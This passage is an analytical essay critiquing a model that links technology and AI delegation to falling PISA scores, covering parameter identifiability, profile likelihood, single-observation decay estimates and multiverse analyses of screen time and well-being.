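Park and colleagues made a similar comparison for the OECD average, where their model does fit best, with an R² of 0.92, against 0.88 for a logistic curve and 0.82 for both a straight line and exponential decay. Each model has two free parameters, but theirs also uses the adoption figures as an input, while the others use only the date. With seven observations, the ranking depends mostly on the sharp drop in the last round, which favours any curve that bends downwards.

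### PISA 2025 as a new test

The PISA 2025 scores are a better test of the model than any of these statistics because they were not used to fit it. The fitted equation implies that, with 95% adoption, the OECD average would fall about 5 points in three years from its 2022 level of 472, while the OECD reports a fall of 9 points.

The model predicts the right direction, and an error of 4 points is not large for a test whose linking error is probably 2 points or more. However, assuming more technology can't produce the 9-point fall, because even complete delegation would lower the average by less than 6 points in three years. Mathematics scores fell by about 2 points a year between 2015 and 2022 and then by 3 a year, when internet adoption in rich countries had little room left to grow. Nothing in the model could speed up the decline once nearly everyone is online.

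The other subjects are harder to explain with the model's single driver, because the students of 2025 had the same internet access whichever subject they were tested on. Yet reading fell by 14 points and science did not change. Park and colleagues fitted only mathematics, so they could reasonably give each subject its own rates of learning and forgetting. That would explain why scores fell at different speeds, but not why reading began to fall faster after 2022 while the slow decline in science stopped. Reading lost as many points in the three years after 2022 as in the seven years before.

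Chatbots arrived in those three years and may affect reading most, because students use them to summarise texts. But this explanation requires a new measure of delegation in place of internet adoption. The 15-country fit uses internet adoption, so it would no longer support the theory.

One pattern in the newer data does favour the model. Schleicher reports that mathematics scores have fallen much less outside the OECD than within it since 2015. Fewer people outside the OECD were online in 2015, so the model predicts a difference in this direction, but so does almost any theory in which rich countries stagnate while poorer ones catch up.

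### What Park and colleagues reply

The paper anticipates the objection that something other than technology lowered the scores, and it gives three answers.

In the paper's series, the average had already fallen from 500 to 489 by 2018, before COVID-19, so the pandemic can't explain the whole decline. But the larger part of the fall, 17 points, came between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the school closures.

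Park and colleagues also argue that the model captures differences between countries, because scores fell more steeply where more people were online. Scores fell in Finland and Sweden and rose in Indonesia and Türkiye. They cite the model's R² of 0.946 as evidence, but that figure mostly reflects how far apart the countries' scores were to begin with. Japan, a rich country with widespread internet access, doesn't fit the pattern, because it scored 2 points higher in 2022 than in 2003.

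Their third answer is that a confounder would have to follow internet adoption across 15 countries on three continents. National wealth does so almost everywhere. Rich countries got the internet early and also had high scores in 2003, which left them less room to improve and more room to fall. In the eight countries in the table, the correlation between a country's 2003 score and its change by 2022 is −0.72. Eight countries is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't explain why the weaker ones gained. But the 2003 scores alone predict much of the pattern that the model attributes to technology.

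Park and colleagues concede that observational data can't establish a cause and say that the PISA analysis demonstrates only "consistency with the model's predictions". That description is fair, and more modest than the abstract, which calls the model "validated". But their reading of the evidence makes it hard for any result to be inconsistent with the model. Mathematics scores fell by 5.6% over two decades, less than the model predicted, and they count this as support too, arguing that tools like calculators must lie in the safe region.

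A stricter test of the model would use the same 102 scores but subtract each country's 2003 score, so that Finland's initial lead over Indonesia did not count towards the fit. It would then measure how well the model predicts the remaining changes. Next, it would randomly reassign the adoption figures to the wrong countries and fit the model again. If Sweden's scores fitted Indonesia's internet history about as well as Sweden's own, internet adoption would not explain those scores.

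## Can country averages determine a model's parameters?

A model can fit its data closely even when the data don't determine its parameters, because quite different parameter values may produce the same curve. A parameter is identifiable if the available data could determine its value. Park and colleagues' warning of a collapse depends on a learning rate, a forgetting rate and several other parameters, and PISA scores provide no information about most of them.

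### Two rates, one curve

Suppose a country's average score changes only because students gain a points a year by learning and lose b points by forgetting. After t years,

score = starting score + (a − b)t

If the score falls by 2 points a year, students could be gaining 10 points and losing 12, or gaining 1 and losing 3. Testing more students or adding more rounds won't separate the gains from the losses, because the score depends only on the difference between them. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter structurally non-identifiable when changes in other parameters can fully compensate for a change in it. Separating the two requires a different kind of measurement, such as tests before and after a long break from school, which would show forgetting on its own.

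Now suppose people learn only from the tasks they do themselves and forget in proportion to D, the share they delegate. This is a stripped-down version of Park and colleagues' equation for skill:

yearly change = a(1 − D) − bD

Learning and forgetting now respond differently to delegation, so perfect data would determine both rates as long as D varies, but real data may not. Suppose D rises from 0.50 to 0.52. A country with a learning rate of 10 and a forgetting rate of 12 goes from losing 1 point a year to losing 1.44, while a country with rates of 1 and 3 goes from losing 1 point to losing 1.08. Nobody could detect that difference of about a third of a point in PISA, where the error in linking two rounds is probably 2 points or more. This problem is called practical non-identifiability, and enough extra data of the same kind can solve it.

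Modellers call a model "sloppy" if its output depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. Such a model can still be useful, and Wieland and colleagues accept that a model can sometimes make precise predictions even when its parameters can't be identified. In the example, both pairs of rates give nearly the same forecast as long as delegation stays near one half. But if people stopped delegating altogether, scores would rise by 10 points a year under the first pair and by 1 under the second. Predicting the effect of an AI-free working day therefore requires knowing the separate rates.

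### Profile likelihood

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, used a statistical tool called the profile likelihood to find out which parameters a data set can determine. It works as follows:

1. Fix one parameter at a chosen value, such as a learning rate of 0.01.
2. Adjust all the other parameters until the model fits as well as it can.
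3. Record the remaining misfit, χ² = Σ((observed − predicted)/σ)², where σ is the measurement error.
4. Repeat for many values of the fixed parameter, and plot the misfit against them.

If the data determine the parameter, the plot is a valley with two steep sides. The 95% confidence interval contains every value whose misfit is within 3.84 of the lowest point. A completely flat profile means that the other parameters can make up for any value of the fixed one, so the data contain no information about it. A profile can also have a lowest point but level off below this cut-off on one or both sides, and the interval then has no limit on those sides. Whether a profile is too shallow is a matter of degree, as *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* notes, so the modeller has some choice in deciding.

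Raue and colleagues tried the method on a model of signalling inside cells, and four of its seven parameters had flat profiles. The instruments measured proteins in units that, like PISA points, are arbitrary, so a larger starting amount of protein could offset a smaller scale factor.

### From one average to 15 countries

When Park and colleagues fitted their model to the OECD average alone, it fitted equally well with any learning rate α from 0.0001 to 0.1, because a different forgetting rate could compensate for the change in α. When they used data from 15 countries, the model clearly fitted best at α = 0.013, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.038.

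The panel helps to estimate both rates because its countries went online at different times. In the simplified equation, when D is near 0, as in Indonesia in 2003, with 2% of people online, a country's score changes by about a points per year, which gives the learning rate. The forgetting rate can be estimated from countries with D near 1, such as Sweden in 2022, with 97% online, where the score changes by about −b points per year. A different pair of rates would fit some of the data worse.

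The upper end of the interval is still nearly five times its lower end. Part of the reason may be H_max, the parameter that converts capability into PISA points. For a country at 500 points, a learning rate of 0.013 with the fitted H_max of 787 gives the same yearly gain from practice as a rate of 0.0094 with an H_max of 1,000. For countries at 360 or 544 points, the two yearly gains differ by less than 0.4 points, while the model's typical error is about 12 points.

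A more serious limitation is that a profile describes uncertainty only within the model. Raue and colleagues state that their method assumes an appropriate model. The model here assumes that Sweden would have had Indonesia's learning rate if few Swedes had been online. Indonesia gained 15 points between 2003 and 2012 and Türkiye gained 25, and in the model such gains can come only from learning through practice. If they came from better schools or rising incomes, the estimate of α includes those effects too.

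The forgetting rate has the same problem. Suppose another cause, such as a decline in reading at home, spreads along with the internet and reduces capability at a rate c. The loss term becomes

−βHD − cHD = −(β + c)HD

The scores depend only on the sum of β and c, so the fitted 0.004 could be all forgetting, or 0.001 of forgetting and 0.003 of something else. This makes β and c structurally non-identifiable in the full model. The published model would still give β a sharp profile because it omits c. Adding more countries would narrow the interval around the sum, but it wouldn't help determine how much of the sum is forgetting.

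*A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* advises modellers to repeat the analysis whenever they change the model. If Park and colleagues added national income to their equation and the profile of β flattened, the panel would no longer be evidence for a particular rate of forgetting.

The estimate's small size is another reason to doubt that it measures forgetting. At a rate of 0.004 a year, people who delegated everything would take 173 years to lose half their skill. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a decay curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which people stopped using a skill. For cognitive skills, half of the eventual loss occurred within about 48 days. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Krakauer's curve levels off instead of falling to zero, but individuals clearly forget far faster than the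 PISA estimate implies.

### What PISA leaves untouched

| Parameter | Meaning | Estimate from PISA | Value in the collapse simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Rate of learning | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| β | Rate of forgetting | 0.004 | 0.03, with 0.01 to 0.10 as alternatives |
| γ | Response to the gap between AI and human | None | 0.5 |
| δ | Social pressure to delegate | None | 0.5 |
| K | AI capability | None | 0.50 to 0.99 |

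The PISA fit did not use the last three parameters because it took delegation from the adoption data. The fit would be the same if people delegated because their employers required it, regardless of how good the AI was.

The forgetting rate estimated from PISA is lower than any rate tried in the simulations. Slower forgetting puts the threshold at a higher level of AI capability, as the paper acknowledges, and it also makes any collapse much slower. At a forgetting rate of 0.03, people who start at a capability of 0.8 and delegate everything fall to 0.002 by the end of the simulation's 200 steps. At a rate of 0.004, they would still be at 0.36 after 200 steps, which would be two centuries if a step is a year, as the PISA fit suggests.

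Park and colleagues concede that the evidence supports only their decay rates, not the threshold. Even this overstates the support for the decay rates, because most of them come from one observation each.

### One observation, one rate

Apart from PISA, the paper estimates forgetting in four fields, using a single formula:

β = −ln(1 − decline)/t

The formula assumes that skill shrinks by a constant proportion in each period. For education, the decline is 17% after four sessions with GPT-4, so β = −ln(0.83)/4 = 0.186/4 = 0.047 per session. The last column below shows how long it would take to lose half the skill at each rate.

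| Field | Decline used | Time | β | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Endoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 35 weeks |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 6 years |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

The paper reports that the model "reproduces" these declines, but a curve with one adjustable rate can always fit a single observation. A straight line that loses 4.25% per session would also fit the 17% loss after session four, as would a sudden loss of 17% in the first session with no change afterwards. A single test after session four cannot distinguish these possibilities, although they predict different losses after 20 sessions: 61% for the exponential curve, 85% for the straight line and 17% for the sudden loss.

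Park and colleagues recognise this, writing that such an estimate "has zero degrees of freedom". They argue that their model is valuable because one structure fits four very different fields. But any curve with an adjustable rate would fit all four, so the fit is not evidence for their structure.

Some of the declines are also questionable as inputs. The 38% for aviation is the share of pilots who failed certain simulator tasks, but the paper treats it as a 38% loss of average capability. A small loss of skill could make many pilots fail if most had been only just good enough to pass. The 30% for navigation comes from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and change in spatial memory. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, not how much either changed, so it could be −0.68 even if the average decline were 3%.

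The 17% is a gap between two groups, not a decline over time. It comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted GPT-4 later scored 17% below a control group that had no AI. For example, if both groups had scored 40 before the lessons, and afterwards the control group scored 60 and the AI group 50, the gap would be 17% even though the AI group had improved by 10 points. The formula would still give a forgetting rate of 0.047 per session. In the model, this result should inform the learning term, α(1 − D), because the AI group missed practice. The result may reflect a failure to learn, and it provides no estimate of β.

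*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has a similar ambiguity. People who never asked for AI help became substantially faster between the first and last phases. In the last phase, where nobody had AI, they solved 3.86 items a minute, while people who had used it earlier solved 3.42. Some or all of that 11% gap could be improvement that the AI users missed. The AI users had also chosen to ask for help, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

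### What constrains the other models

Several other models from 2026 describe how AI use and skill affect each other, and most are even less constrained by data. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) explain what calibrating their model would require, though they do not present it as calibrated. A researcher would have to record which tasks each person delegates and how well they do the rest. Even that would not identify skill if people choose which tasks to delegate, because they may keep the easy ones. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend not allowing AI on some randomly chosen tasks.

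The paper illustrates the arithmetic with an invented data set of four periods, in which delegation rises from 20% to 38% and skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The procedure assumes a fixed speed of learning instead of estimating it, and gives a decay parameter of 2.38. But the equation fits the same data slightly better with no learning and a decay parameter of 0.93. The example was only meant to show the steps, but with real data this limited, a researcher could not tell whether anyone was learning.

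Average skill may contain no information about how fast skill changes, even in a long series. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, simulate people who switch between working with AI and working alone. Once the population has settled, its average skill is

1 − (1 − η)x

where x is the share of people using AI and η is the lowest level to which disuse can reduce anyone's skill. The speed at which skill adapts has dropped out. If 40% use AI and η is 0, the average is 0.6 at any speed.

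The spread of skill, unlike the average, depends on how often people switch and how quickly skill adapts. If people switch often and skill adapts slowly, almost everyone ends up near 0.6. If people rarely switch and skill adapts quickly, the population splits into experts and people who can do little alone. For two of the cases that Frigerio and colleagues simulate, their formula gives standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.42 around the same average. PISA publishes the spread of scores, but family background and schools also affect it, so we could not infer from it how quickly skill adapts without further information. Data on current AI use would not be enough either. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) gives the example of two people who use AI identically today, one a recent adopter with years of practice beforehand and the other a long-time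 user who has lost the skill.

Frigerio and colleagues take the time scale of skill decay from earlier research, which suggests half-lives of weeks to months, and choose the other values for illustration. Krakauer's model rests on more evidence. Its decay rate comes from the meta-analysis, though that measured skill loss from disuse, not from reliance on a tool. Krakauer also grades the support for each part of the theory in a table, and rates the support for two stable states as moderate and indirect. In the model, a well-trained person's skill collapses when a tool is available more than about 87% of the time and returns only when availability falls below about 38%. These thresholds follow from the chosen parameters, and nobody has observed either one.

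Jolakoski and colleagues say they know of no multi-year data on how sustained AI use changes human cognition that they could fit their model to. They therefore vary the strength of AI's effects on reasoning and knowledge. In one set of runs, AI directly weakens reasoning by a fixed amount but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. When that help is weak, reasoning falls by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1 on an IQ-like scale. When it is stronger, reasoning rises by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2. Without data on how strong that help is, the model can't predict whether AI will make people better or worse at thinking.

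Some of the models separate the two meanings of erosion. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) has one parameter for the weak learning that comes with AI help and another for atrophy from disuse. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which models firms' investment in their workers' skills, also has separate rates for learning and erosion. Fitting these models to average scores would again raise the problem of estimating two rates from a single curve.

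A model's prediction of an abrupt collapse can also depend on an assumption that data from before the collapse can hardly test. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), an exponent sets how much existing ability helps people to learn. If the exponent is 1, greater reliance on AI reduces ability smoothly towards zero. If it is 2, ability falls gradually only as far as one half, and a little more reliance then sends it to zero. A society whose ability had fallen from 0.9 to 0.8 could be on either path. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) derives conditions under which more AI assistance lowers productivity or polarises skill. Such theoretical work is useful for identifying which quantities to measure, but it can't replace the measurements.

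### What decline and recovery would reveal

Different mechanisms can produce the same loss of skill at one moment but different patterns of loss over time. If skill fades at a constant proportional rate, people lose most in the first months and less later. If delegation and skill loss increase each other, the loss may be small at first and then accelerate. Two tests of the same people can't distinguish these patterns, but a longer series of tests taken without AI could.

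Data on how people recover their skill after they stop using AI would be even more informative. In Park and colleagues' equation, learning requires existing skill, so recovery is slow at first. In Frigerio and colleagues' equation, people improve fastest when they are furthest from full skill. In the table below, both equations start at a skill of 0.05. The first uses Park and colleagues' simulation values, and the speed of the second is set so that both reach 0.80 after 82 steps.

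| Steps without AI | Park and colleagues | Frigerio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A researcher who tested people only at the start and the end would find no difference between the equations, but a test after 20 steps would easily reveal one.

The speed of recovery would also help distinguish explanations that PISA scores alone can't separate. If students had merely stopped trying, their scores should rebound as soon as they had a reason to try. If they had once learned the skill but now found it hard to retrieve, they should relearn it faster than beginners learn it. Krakauer draws on this distinction between skill that is lost and skill that is only inaccessible. If students had never learned the skill, they should progress at about the same pace as beginners.

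PISA has no data on skill recovery, because internet use has only spread since 2003 and none of the 15 countries in the panel went back to working without it.

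## What have multiverse analyses of screen time taught?

Researchers can look for a link between technology and skill by correlating a measure of technology use with a measure of performance, without estimating rates of learning and forgetting. But they still have to decide which measures to use, whom to include and what to control for, and two competent researchers can decide differently and get different answers from the same data. A multiverse analysis shows how much those decisions affect the result. The prominent multiverse analyses of screens and the internet mostly concern well-being rather than skill, but the disputes over their methods apply equally to PISA.

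### How a multiverse is built

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options for each analytic choice, run every combination (each is called a specification) and report all the results. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers in many fields, gives a small example in which three ways to measure a variable, two ways to clean the data, three statistical models and two methods of estimation make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses of one question. If a researcher publishes only one of them, readers can't know what results the other 35 would have given.

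Each optional control variable doubles the number of possible specifications. Ten allow 1,024 combinations and 20 allow more than a million. Sara Steegen, Andrew Gelman and colleagues, who named multiverse analysis in 2016, used between 120 and 210 specifications to re-examine a study of fertility and women's political attitudes. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, call these "rookie numbers" by current standards.

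Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a closely related method, specification curve analysis, at about the same time. The psychologist Amy Orben explains it in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter that grew out of a 2019 paper with Andrew Przybylski. Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. It has three steps:

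1. **List the specifications.** Researchers could reasonably differ on which storms to include, how to rate the femininity of a name, which controls to add and what kind of regression to run. Simonsohn and colleagues counted 1,728 reasonable combinations.
2. **Plot the estimates.** They sorted the results from lowest to highest, which produces a curve. Marks below the curve indicate the choices behind each estimate, so a reader can see whether, for example, all the large ones come from a single way of rating names.
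3. **Test the whole curve.** The 1,728 results are not independent, because they all use the same storms. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore created data sets in which names had no connection with deaths, ran all the specifications on each, and compared the real curve with these.

Most of the estimates were in the direction of the original claim, but few were statistically significant. Taken together, the estimates did not differ significantly from what chance would produce.

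With hurricanes, a researcher can break the connection between names and deaths by shuffling the names. This does not work for survey data, because shuffling technology use among teenagers would also break its connection with family income and every other control. Orben instead subtracted the estimated effect of technology from each teenager's well-being score, to create data in which technology has no effect. She then drew random samples of teenagers from these data and recalculated the whole curve for each sample.

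### How a few choices changed the answer

Orben and Przybylski applied the method to surveys of 355,358 teenagers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The associations below are in standard deviations, so −0.035 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation higher have well-being 0.035 standard deviations lower.

| Survey | Specifications run | Median association | With controls | Without controls |
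|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | −0.034 | −0.035 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | 0.001 | −0.013 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 20,004 | −0.032 | −0.005 | −0.068 |

The British survey allows 603,979,752 specifications, of which Orben and Przybylski ran a selection. Well-being could be the average of any combination of 24 questions that teenagers answered or of 25 that their caregivers answered. The researchers allowed any combination because earlier studies had mixed questions from different scales in many ways. There were also six measures of technology use, and each analysis could include a set of controls or leave it out, so the total is (2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2. Letting the individual controls vary as well would have raised the total above a trillion.

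Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, but the association was larger than chance would produce. In each of the three surveys, the real curve's median was further from zero than the median of any of the 500 simulated curves. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify changes in policy.

For comparison, they ran the same analysis for other habits and traits. In the first American survey, eating potatoes was associated with well-being nearly as negatively as technology use was, and being bullied more than four times as negatively. In the British survey, the association for wearing glasses was about one and a half times as negative as that for technology use. These ratios are unstable when the association with technology use is close to zero, as in Monitoring the Future, where listening to music was about 33 times as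 negative. Eating potatoes presumably doesn't make teenagers unhappy, so its association gives an idea of how strongly two answers in such a survey can correlate without one causing the other.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who considers social media a major cause of mental illness among teenage girls, disputed the conclusion together with the psychologist Jean Twenge. In 2022 they and two colleagues reran the analysis on the same surveys. With the original choices they got the original results, as Haidt recounts in After Babel's *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023). They then made four changes:

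- They analysed social media and other activities separately instead of combining them with television.
- They analysed girls and boys separately.
- They dropped controls that might be part of how technology does harm.
- They gave each well-being scale equal weight, so that a scale with many parts could not dominate.

Among girls, the median association between social media use and mental health was now between −0.11 and −0.24. Haidt describes this as equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.20 with poor mental health, which would account for about 4% of the variation, ten times Orben and Przybylski's maximum.

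The two results are compatible because one describes the average over all teenagers and all screens, and the other describes girls on social media. Orben and Przybylski's own results also differ by type of screen use. In the British survey, the median association was −0.056 for social media but 0.013 for electronic games. The disagreement over size has also narrowed. Haidt cites a 2020 review in which Orben puts the correlation between social media use and well-being at −0.10 to −0.15 for boys and girls together.

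The choice of controls is harder to settle. The British controls included how close teenagers felt to their parents and how they felt about school. As with bullying and phones, social media could do harm partly by distancing teenagers from their parents, or a distant relationship could separately cause both unhappiness and more time online. The survey data are consistent with both explanations, so the difference between −0.068 and −0.005 reflects a disagreement about causes that running more specifications can't resolve.

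The results also depended on who rated the teenagers' well-being. The median association was −0.046 when teenagers rated their own and almost zero when caregivers did. A teenager in a bad mood may answer more negatively about everything, including time spent online, which would create an association between the two answers. Caregivers may also fail to notice distress. Mood is less of a problem in PISA, because students report their device use but don't grade their own tests.

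The debate has since moved from how large the association is to whether it is causal. In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that the harm is widespread enough to affect population-level figures. In *Social media and youth mental health*, Sewall and Parry (2024) had already objected that such claims often rest on correlations and ignore developmental, environmental, social and psychological confounders.

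### Small correlations and national averages

An association that accounts for 0.4% of the variation among individuals could still matter for a country's average. The square root of 0.004 is 0.063, so one extra standard deviation of technology use goes with a difference of 0.063 standard deviations in the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the same were true of PISA scores and that the association were causal. A standard deviation in PISA is about 100 points, so if the average student's use rose by one standard deviation, the national average would fall by about 6 points, nearly half of the fall in reading since 2022. Explaining the whole 28-point fall since 2015 would take a rise of more than four standard deviations, which is hard to imagine.

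With a correlation of 0.20, each standard deviation would lower scores by 20 points, and a rise of 1.4 standard deviations would be enough. The choices on which the two teams differed would therefore matter a great deal in a debate about reading scores. But neither team studied reading scores, and an effect on mood doesn't imply an effect on skill. The British questionnaires included a few items about concentration, such as whether a child is easily distracted, but the broader measures averaged these with items about sadness, friendships and behaviour.

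Haidt adds that correlations among individuals can miss effects on the whole group. If most girls socialise through Instagram, a girl who quits may become isolated, so users and non-users can be equally unhappy even if all of them would be better off without Instagram. In the equation that separated these effects, the group effect γ would be large and the individual effect β near zero. This is a reasonable argument for studying groups, but it also means a small individual correlation can no longer count as evidence against the theory.

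### What a share of significant results means

The multiverse analysis closest to the subject of skill concerns television and attention. In 2004, Dimitri Christakis and colleagues reported that children who watched more television early in life had more attention problems later. In *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems*, McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021) ran 848 models on data for 2,108 children from the same American survey. Only 166 models (19.6%) showed a statistically significant link, and most of those relied on questionable choices. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the team believed the positive results reflected oddities in the data set. The team concluded that the survey offers no compelling evidence of harm.

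The figure of 19.6% depends on which models the team chose to run. Brand, Dixon and McBee (2019) reported in a conference poster with the same main title that 4 of 82 analytic paths, or 5%, were significant. The fourfold increase over two years does not mean that the case against television became four times stronger.

A low share of significant results is also weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. McBee and colleagues reason that if television did harm attention, most of the justifiable analyses should give significant results. That holds only if most of the analyses have a good chance of detecting the effect. If each had a 40% chance, on average 40% of them would be significant even though the effect was real. Readers also can't compare 19.6% with the 5% that chance would produce in independent tests, because all the models use data from the same children, and a single chance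 pattern could make hundreds of them significant at once.

In the poster, children with a difficult temperament watched more television. If parents use television to calm restless toddlers, and restless toddlers are more likely to have attention problems later, television and attention problems will correlate even if television has no effect on attention.

Vuorre and Przybylski (2024), in *A Multiverse Analysis of the Associations Between Internet Use and Well-Being*, obtained a far more uniform result, and a positive one. They used interviews that Gallup conducted with 2,414,294 people aged 15 and over in 168 countries between 2006 and 2021. There were eight outcomes, including life satisfaction, positive and negative experiences, and a sense of purpose. For most of them, the count was:

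3 internet questions × 6 age groups × 2 sexes × 64 sets of controls × 2 weighting options = 4,608

The 64 sets come from including or leaving out each of six controls: income, education, employment, relationship status, health problems, and the ability to afford food and shelter. Two of the outcomes had 3,072 specifications each, which brings the total to 33,792. Of these, 84.9% showed a significant positive association between internet access or use and well-being, 14.7% showed no significant association, and 0.4% showed a significant negative one. The typical difference was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. One cluster of negative results came from women aged 15 to 24. Those who had used the internet in the past week were less content with where they lived.

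Vuorre and Przybylski's data cover 168 countries, but they subtracted each country's average from its residents' answers about the internet. The results are therefore associations within countries, not between them, and can't support a claim that countries become happier as they go online.

The associations generally shrank with more controls but usually stayed positive. A real benefit of the internet could produce this pattern, but so could imperfect controls. About 30% of respondents gave Gallup only an income range or no income at all, and Gallup filled in the missing amounts. Controlling for an inaccurate measure of income removes only part of income's influence, so richer people's greater well-being could still make the internet look beneficial. Vuorre and Przybylski themselves call the evidence for a causal claim "less than thin".

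*Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, a commentary on research into teenagers and social media, argues that the pair's work combines groups and technologies that should be analyzed separately. This multiverse does separate age groups and sexes, but people would answer yes to "Have you used the internet in the past seven days?" whether they had video-called a grandparent or spent six hours on TikTok. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) replied that the commentary lacks "genuine scientific inquiry".

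The 84.9% is the share of specifications that gave a positive result, not the probability that the internet improves well-being. Rohrer and colleagues call confusing the two an "illusion of probability", a term from earlier work on how to display multiverses. If Vuorre and Przybylski had added four more optional controls unrelated to the internet or well-being, they would have had 540,672 specifications instead of 33,792. The share of positive results would have stayed much the same, and the extra specifications would have added no information about the internet.

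### Which analyses belong together

A single summary of a multiverse makes sense only if all the specifications are meant to estimate the same thing. In *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, Semken and Rossell (2022) argue that Orben and Przybylski's median fails this condition in two ways.

The median gives every set of controls the same weight, including sets that leave out something important. Suppose technology has no association with well-being after controlling for family background, but an association of −0.068 without this control. Half of the specifications include the control and give about zero, and the other half give about −0.068, so the median is around −0.034. With enough teenagers, a test of that median will always report a significant association where none exists. In one simple case that Semken and Rossell simulated, the false positive rate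 reached 100%.

The British results resemble this example. The overall median of −0.032 is about halfway between −0.005 with controls and −0.068 without them. That figure is too far from zero if the controls are right, but it may be too close to zero if Twenge and Haidt are right that some of the controls remove part of the harm from the estimate.

A median can also hide differences that cancel out. When British caregivers rated teenagers' well-being, its median association with technology use was almost zero, yet technology use typically accounted for 0.3% of the variation. That corresponds to an association of about 0.05, either positive or negative, so many specifications must have been clearly positive and many others clearly negative. Semken and Rossell's reanalysis found that the association differs by device, gender and who assesses the teenager.

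Semken and Rossell propose estimating each combination of technology and outcome separately and weighting each set of controls by how strongly the data support it. The weights are based on a stricter version of the BIC, the statistic that Park and colleagues used to compare models. This weighting guards against leaving out controls that clearly matter. But the data can support a control equally well whether it is a confounder or part of the harm, because both predict well-being. Semken and Rossell therefore describe their results as associations, not effects.

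Choosing controls requires knowledge from outside the data. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, suggest drawing a diagram of what causes what and using it to decide which variables to include. The diagram also helps researchers avoid controlling for colliders, variables that both the exposure and the outcome influence. Suppose that schools send students to remedial classes either for low scores or for constant phone use. Among students in those classes, those who rarely use a phone are there because of their low scores, so phone use will appear to go with higher scores. Controlling for remedial classes would create this misleading association even if phone use and scores were unrelated among students overall.

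In 2021, Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad proposed a way to decide which options belong in the same multiverse. Researchers should freely vary options that are interchangeable, such as two equally accurate ways of scoring the same questionnaire. Options are not interchangeable if one measures the concept better, gives a more precise estimate or answers a different question, such as one about girls instead of all teenagers. When researchers don't know whether two options are interchangeable, they should run a separate multiverse for each.

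In their guide, Short and colleagues distinguish defensible analyses from equivalent ones. An analysis is defensible if a researcher could justify it to reviewers as the only one in the paper. An analysis of boys and an analysis of girls are both defensible but not equivalent, and the average of their results may describe neither group. Choices that are defensible separately can also combine badly, such as using a strict rule to discard outliers from a small sample and then fitting a complex model.

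Rohrer and colleagues expect researchers often to be unsure which options are equivalent, because social scientists seldom know the causal structure of what they study. Researchers could also decide what counts as equivalent after seeing which analyses support their view. Rohrer and colleagues therefore think a multiverse works best as criticism of a published result, by showing what results other choices could have given. For example, Orben and Przybylski found that the choices behind Twenge's earlier results for social media in Monitoring the Future gave a more negative association than about 88% of the alternatives.

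A multiverse can also persuade sceptics that a result is robust, but only if they accept the list of specifications, and Twenge and Haidt did not. Rohrer and colleagues are most doubtful about using a multiverse to answer a question. If the analyses address different questions, the spread of results partly reflects confusion about what the researcher wanted to know.

### A multiverse for countries and AI

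A multiverse analysis could also test the claim that AI lowers national test scores. The table lists analytic choices that researchers might defend when using PISA 2025 data.

| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Reading, mathematics, science, or the average of the three | 4 |
| Exposure and lag | Internet penetration or device hours, each from the same round or one or two rounds earlier; weekly chatbot use or the OECD's index of AI use, from 2025 only | 8 |
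| Countries | All participants, OECD members, or those that met the sampling standards | 3 |
| Comparison | Scores in 2025, or changes since 2022 | 2 |
| Controls | Any combination of GDP per capita, migrant share, weeks of school closure, share of 15-year-olds covered, and reported effort | 32 |
| Weights | Countries count equally, or in proportion to their students | 2 |

This makes 4 × 8 × 3 × 2 × 32 × 2 = 12,288 specifications, of which only a quarter (3,072) involve AI. The rest concern the internet or devices, so 80% of all specifications could link technology to lower scores even if most of those involving AI showed nothing. A headline such as "80% of 12,000 analyses link AI to lower scores" could therefore mislead readers.

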